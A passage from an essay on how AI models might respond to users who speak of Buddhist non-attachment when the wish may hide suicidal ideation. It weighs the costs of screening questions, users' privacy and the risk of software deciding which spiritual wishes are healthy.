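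Whether a model makes this error probably depends on what it learns about non-attachment. Training that rewarded it for praising detachment would make the error more likely, while training on teachers who correct students' misunderstandings might make it less likely. Boundless care seems the most useful of the four principles here, because it gives the model a reason to ask how the person is doing even when everything they say sounds advanced. Developers could test the effect of such training by running matched conversations with the four users on the same model before and after it. Until someone does, even a model fluent in Buddhism should still ask how the person is doing.

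### What the procedure would cost

The first question barely burdens the meditator. The direct question about wishing to be dead is more intrusive, and someone who has practised happily for twelve years could reasonably find it insulting. But if the assistant asks it only when it sees a sign, it will miss calm people who give none. A fair compromise would be to ask everyone who wants to weaken desire in general, after explaining why, and to ask people with a narrower aim only if something suggests the need, so that the meditator would rarely be asked.

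Privacy is a harder problem because an assistant following the procedure over several weeks has to remember what someone wants to keep, who their friends are and perhaps that they once wished to be dead. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and that users often can't tell how a company will store or use what they disclose. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. They may stop being honest with an assistant if they become afraid of what might happen if they tell it.

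Before asking, the assistant should therefore say what it will store and who might see it. This will put some people off answering, but hiding the consequences to get an honest answer would be worse. The assistant should also let people read and delete its notes. It shouldn't promise complete confidentiality, because the promise might be false. People in the survey who had received such promises also tended to rely on AI more, though the promises may not have been the cause.

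The drawback that would trouble many Buddhists most is that software would be deciding which spiritual wishes are healthy. Buddhists disagree about what craving for non-existence includes. If one assistant applied a single reading to everyone who asked, that reading could gradually become the standard one, although no tradition had chosen it. An assistant can reduce this risk by asking questions more often than it gives verdicts and by saying where teachers differ, but it will still have to make some judgements. If it declines to help the person who believes they deserve nothing, for example, it is judging how people should regard themselves.

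Telling the meditator that her desire is wholesome would also be risky, because she might take this as an expert's verdict and stop examining the desire. The assistant could instead explain how Buddhist teachers distinguish wholesome desire from craving, and say that she and her teacher can judge better than it can which one she has.
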